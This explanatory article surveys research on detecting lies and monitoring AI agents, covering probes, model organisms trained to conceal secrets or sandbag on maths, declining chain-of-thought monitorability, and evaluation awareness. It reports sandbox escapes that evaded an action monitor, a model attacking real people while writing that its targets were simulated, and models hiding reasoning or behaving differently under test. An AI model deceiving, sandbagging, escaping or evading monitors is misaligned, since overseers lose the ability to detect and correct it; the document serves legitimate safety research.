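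A long task gives a monitor more chances to notice something. Suppose an agent's scheme takes ten harmful steps, and a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. It then catches the agent at some point with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

whereas a scheme that takes a single step gets through nine times out of ten. Honest tasks also become longer, however, and each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Length causes trouble for particular methods as well. In Google's tests on Gemini, a plain linear probe missed nearly every attack inside very long prompts, and Lampinen and colleagues saw truth directions reverse in the course of a conversation. Verbalizers cost too much to run on every position of a long transcript.

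More transcripts produce more flags for people to read, though the added volume does not by itself change a detector's error rates or the share of its flags that are right. When deception is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so if traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the company has to halve its false-positive rate. The probe for falsified information in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. At those rates, it would catch 568 of 1,000 falsified records before traffic doubled, but only 378 of 2,000 afterward at the stricter threshold.

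The effects of greater capability are harder to predict. A more capable model might represent the truth more clearly, which would help a probe, or it might get better at hiding evidence.

### Four detectors on 31 models

Until 2026, most evidence on lie detection came from Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared the results with each model's capability rather than its size. Size can be a poor guide to capability. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ranks Llama 3.3 70B below a version of Qwen 3.5 that has only 2 billion parameters but reasons in writing before it answers.

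| Detector | What it uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Written reasoning and reply | GPT-5.5 Pro rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied, and 8 or more counts as a lie |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | A linear probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations after the reply | Someone asks the model whether it lied, and a probe reads the activation at its "yes" or "no" |
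| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities | The model answers 50 fixed yes-or-no questions, and a classifier looks at how strongly it leans each way |

Only the Did-You-Lie probe is new. Its training examples include models that lie and then confess, and others that lie and then insist they were honest, so the probe can't succeed by copying the model's answer.

For the first test, the researchers collected trivia questions that each model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They asked each question twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction or role that called for lying. They used 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

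All four detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same n models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 for how well a detector works on them, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ is 1 when the two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 31 models, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. Chance alone would rarely produce values this high, but at the lower end many models don't fit the trend. Results for the Did-You-Lie probe departed furthest from their trend.

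Cooney and colleagues take the trend as some evidence that a model's representation of its own honesty becomes easier to read as the model improves. The trend could also arise because stronger models follow instructions to lie more consistently or take on a deceptive role more fully, either of which would give a detector more to find. The researchers warn that some of the role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false claim, and they use this test mainly to compare detectors.

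Accuracy on prompted lies also seems to level off below what a developer would want. After a long search over training data, layers and types of classifier, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1. Training the Apollo probe on the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues lowered its median from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Models trained to lie

The second test used 13 model organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some have habits borrowed from AuditBench. For example, one avoids giving help that could increase animal suffering, and another makes up citations when asked about AI safety. Others believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing. The last kind deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but answers normally in other languages.

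To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret and had Claude Opus 4.7 generate about 2,000 questions. They recorded the original model's answers with that prompt and had GPT-5.5 tidy them up. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the questions and tidied answers. The trained model discusses its secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its reply.

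The detectors then had to separate these denials from honest ones. Someone might ask a model with a gender secret whether it knows the user's gender, where its denial is a lie, and whether it knows the user's age or hair colour, where the same denial is true. These are the medians for the three detectors that do not read the written reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
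|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but at that threshold it is barely better than guessing. A better threshold would recover only some of the loss, because the rankings got worse too.

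To test whether the training caused the poor results, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the gender secret as an instruction. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so they apparently can't detect this style of lie whether it comes from training or an instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version and fell only when the secret came from training, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the drop.

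The reasoning judge kept a median of 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers built those models in a way that favours it. They kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, so that they could verify it. The models therefore learned to write things like "I do know the user is female" shortly before denying it, and the judge reads this text. A model that never wrote down its hidden belief would not have passed the check, so the score covers only models that do, and the judge made mistakes even on those.

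Nobody yet knows whether trained lies become easier to detect as models improve. The encouraging trend covers only prompted lies, and all 13 organisms have 27 billion parameters. They also learned their secrets from transcripts of a model following a system prompt, which may leave different traces from those of a lie that emerges during ordinary training. None of them had practised evading the detectors. Cooney and colleagues also worry that strong models, but not weaker ones, could recognise a test of lie detectors, tell clumsy lies during it and save subtler ones for later.

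### Llama's false confessions

Better models may make better test subjects. Cooney and colleagues surveyed earlier model organisms and found that many developers had built theirs on Llama 3.3 70B, and that even the more careful checks of belief left room for doubt. For instance, the developers of the secret-word models kept the word out of the training data, so that a model would have to work the word out before it could hint at it. Another group trained models to fail reading questions when the prompt contained a phrase from a certain family, then tested them with new phrases from the same family. In both cases, though, the model could have learned a pattern of inputs and outputs without representing any secret. One of the survey's strongest cases was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's auditing game. It also exploited reward-model errors that its training hadn't covered, but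 its weights are not public.

Llama's answers to questions about itself were unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model yes-or-no questions about whether it had hidden goals, had been trained in concealment or cheated on evaluations. It had none of these traits, but it answered yes to 17–27% of the questions, depending on the dataset. If the model had a 20% chance of falsely answering yes to each question, independently of the others, an auditor who asked ten questions would get at least one false yes 89% of the time.

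This undermines both confessions and detector failures as evidence. A Llama-based model organism may confess to something the unmodified model would also have confessed to, so the confession doesn't confirm that the organism knows its secret. And a detector may fail on such a model because the model represents its own traits only vaguely and has no clear belief that its denial would contradict. Anyone who repeats these experiments should first ask the unmodified model the same questions.

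### Other people's beliefs

To deceive someone on purpose, a model has to keep track of what that person believes. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories about a character who misses an event and so holds a false belief. Suppose Ana puts milk in a jug and leaves the room, and someone then replaces the milk with water. A reader who follows the story knows that the jug contains water and that Ana thinks it contains milk.

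In 2025, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes to find representations of other people's beliefs in the activations of language models of different sizes. Larger models represented these beliefs more accurately, and so did models with further training after the first stage. Control tests suggested that the probes weren't just exploiting chance patterns in the data. But changing the wording of the prompt could make the representations less accurate. The researchers also corrected some of the models' wrong answers by editing activations.

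If this holds for the largest models, a monitor might one day be able to read what an agent thinks its manager believes. To recognise an intention to mislead, the monitor would also need to tell whether the agent is trying to bring that belief about, because a good teacher also keeps track of what a pupil wrongly believes.

### Whether stronger models write down their reasoning

Written reasoning reveals a lot partly because models need it. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out its steps has to produce text that a monitor can read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this and other kinds of oversight might weaken. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measurements from its tests of new models, published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.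 Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, based on how long a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had got beyond about 6. This means that much more thinking can now take place without leaving any text. The figure doesn't show how long a scheme Astra could plan without writing anything down, because deciding how to hide a failed test from a supervisor is not a maths problem.

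The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words, so in this respect a longer task makes monitoring easier. The test covers only models that were told to omit something, and AISI has no figures on how often models do so without being told.

OpenAI had studied the same ability earlier in 2026 and found that models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when they knew that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and with additional training after the first stage. OpenAI thought this ability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

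By November, OpenAI researchers had concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues (2026), examines what makes models better at reasoning without text and at controlling the text they write. Reasoning without text improved as base models, which have had only the first stage of training, got better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that further training reduces control, unless the effect depends on the kind of training. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform.

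The finding about prediction is more troubling because every developer is trying to build base models that predict text better. A company could decide not to train on certain data, but it is unlikely to give up better prediction, which is what makes its next model worth releasing.

Developers report the same tendency in their newest models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey (2026) mentions both findings in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post explaining a change of direction at Anthropic.

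### Actions and excuses

Monitors that watch only a model's actions have also become less effective. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts in the same sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which may be because each extra step is another chance to be seen. According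 to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

Reasoning can also mislead when the model writes plenty of it. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers did similar things, though to a lesser extent.

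It isn't clear what the model believed. If its answer to the direct question counts as its belief, it attacked while believing that real people would suffer, and its written reasoning was an excuse. But it may have held one view while working on the task and the other while answering a question, and been sincere both times. In either case, a monitor that trusted the reasoning would conclude that the model meant no harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

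### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects every method that relies on tests, including those used to measure detectors. AISI reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a weak criterion, since a careful model might also consider that possibility during a real task.

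Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, by a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading activations examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect this awareness to a specific choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

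Anthropic published these figures, but LessWrong critic cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. A model that suspects a test may behave just as it would otherwise, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude, or it may behave better because of the suspicion, in which case the audit makes it look safer than it is. The 43% is compatible with either. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would help show which is happening.

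The percentage also depends on the readings. A judge that says a state "shaped" a choice is inferring a cause from descriptions, and CHIVE found that such descriptions hardly ever identify why a model did something. The rise from 32% to 43% is probably more reliable than either number, if Anthropic's tools worked equally well on all four models.

### The growing demand for activation readings

Lindsey, describing the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, says the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations. The team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of incidents, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

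The case for trying to read a model's activations is strong. When a model solves a problem without writing anything, the intermediate results still pass through its activations, as "spider" did in Anthropic's test of the Jacobian lens. Probes also add little to the cost of running a model, so a company could use them on all its traffic.

A probe can become the better source of evidence without becoming more accurate. If a judge that reads written reasoning falls from a balanced accuracy of 0.82 to 0.6 on the next generation of models, it will do worse than a probe that stays at 0.65. Written reasoning also provides many of the labels that researchers use to train and check their probes, so probes will become harder to validate as that reasoning becomes less informative. It would help to know how well current probes do on problems that a model solves without writing out any reasoning. Published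 tests of lie detectors mostly use trivia and facts about the model itself, which require hardly any reasoning.

### Are whole networks legible?

All of this assumes that activations are hard to read, and in October 2026 a widely discussed essay disputed that. Researchers usually work with directions because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. It computes a number a from the activation it receives and adds that multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream, so the MLP's whole output is

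a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Superposition is the standard explanation for why neurons appear to mix unrelated concepts. On this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons represents several concepts with the same neurons, and nobody can read the network without first separating the concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. It was responding to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Other odd combinations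 come from neurons that start by detecting one pattern and add related ones during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the combination arbitrary.

Cammarata's estimates of neuron interpretability are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic studied a small language model and scored its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these signals have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Results were similar for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

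If that is right, larger networks are not necessarily harder to read. Cammarata trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and could read all of them. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response one includes.

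Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay, but *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The figures of 90% and less than 0.01% may measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function a person can name. Hilton may be asking for an account of how all those neurons together produce what the model does, which a list of names doesn't provide. In a model with a million neurons, even the small remainder of 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, enough to hold a great deal that nobody has looked at.

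Hilton's standard is too strict for reading beliefs and goals, because researchers don't need to understand a whole network to find out whether it thinks it is being tested. Cammarata's is too loose, because a neuron that responds to the idea of testing could be active either because the model suspects a test or because the user asked about exams. Probes and words in the Jacobian lens have the same ambiguity. Legible neurons would give researchers better parts to work with, but researchers would still have to show which combination of parts makes up a belief.

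In the essay, Cammarata argues for returning to the complete reverse-engineering that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had abandoned in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. That team would judge the approach by whether neurons help with a measurable task, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) report early results of that kind in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A detector that needs no labels would be especially useful for lies,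 because trustworthy labels for them are scarce, but harmful text is much easier to detect than lies because people can recognise it by reading it.
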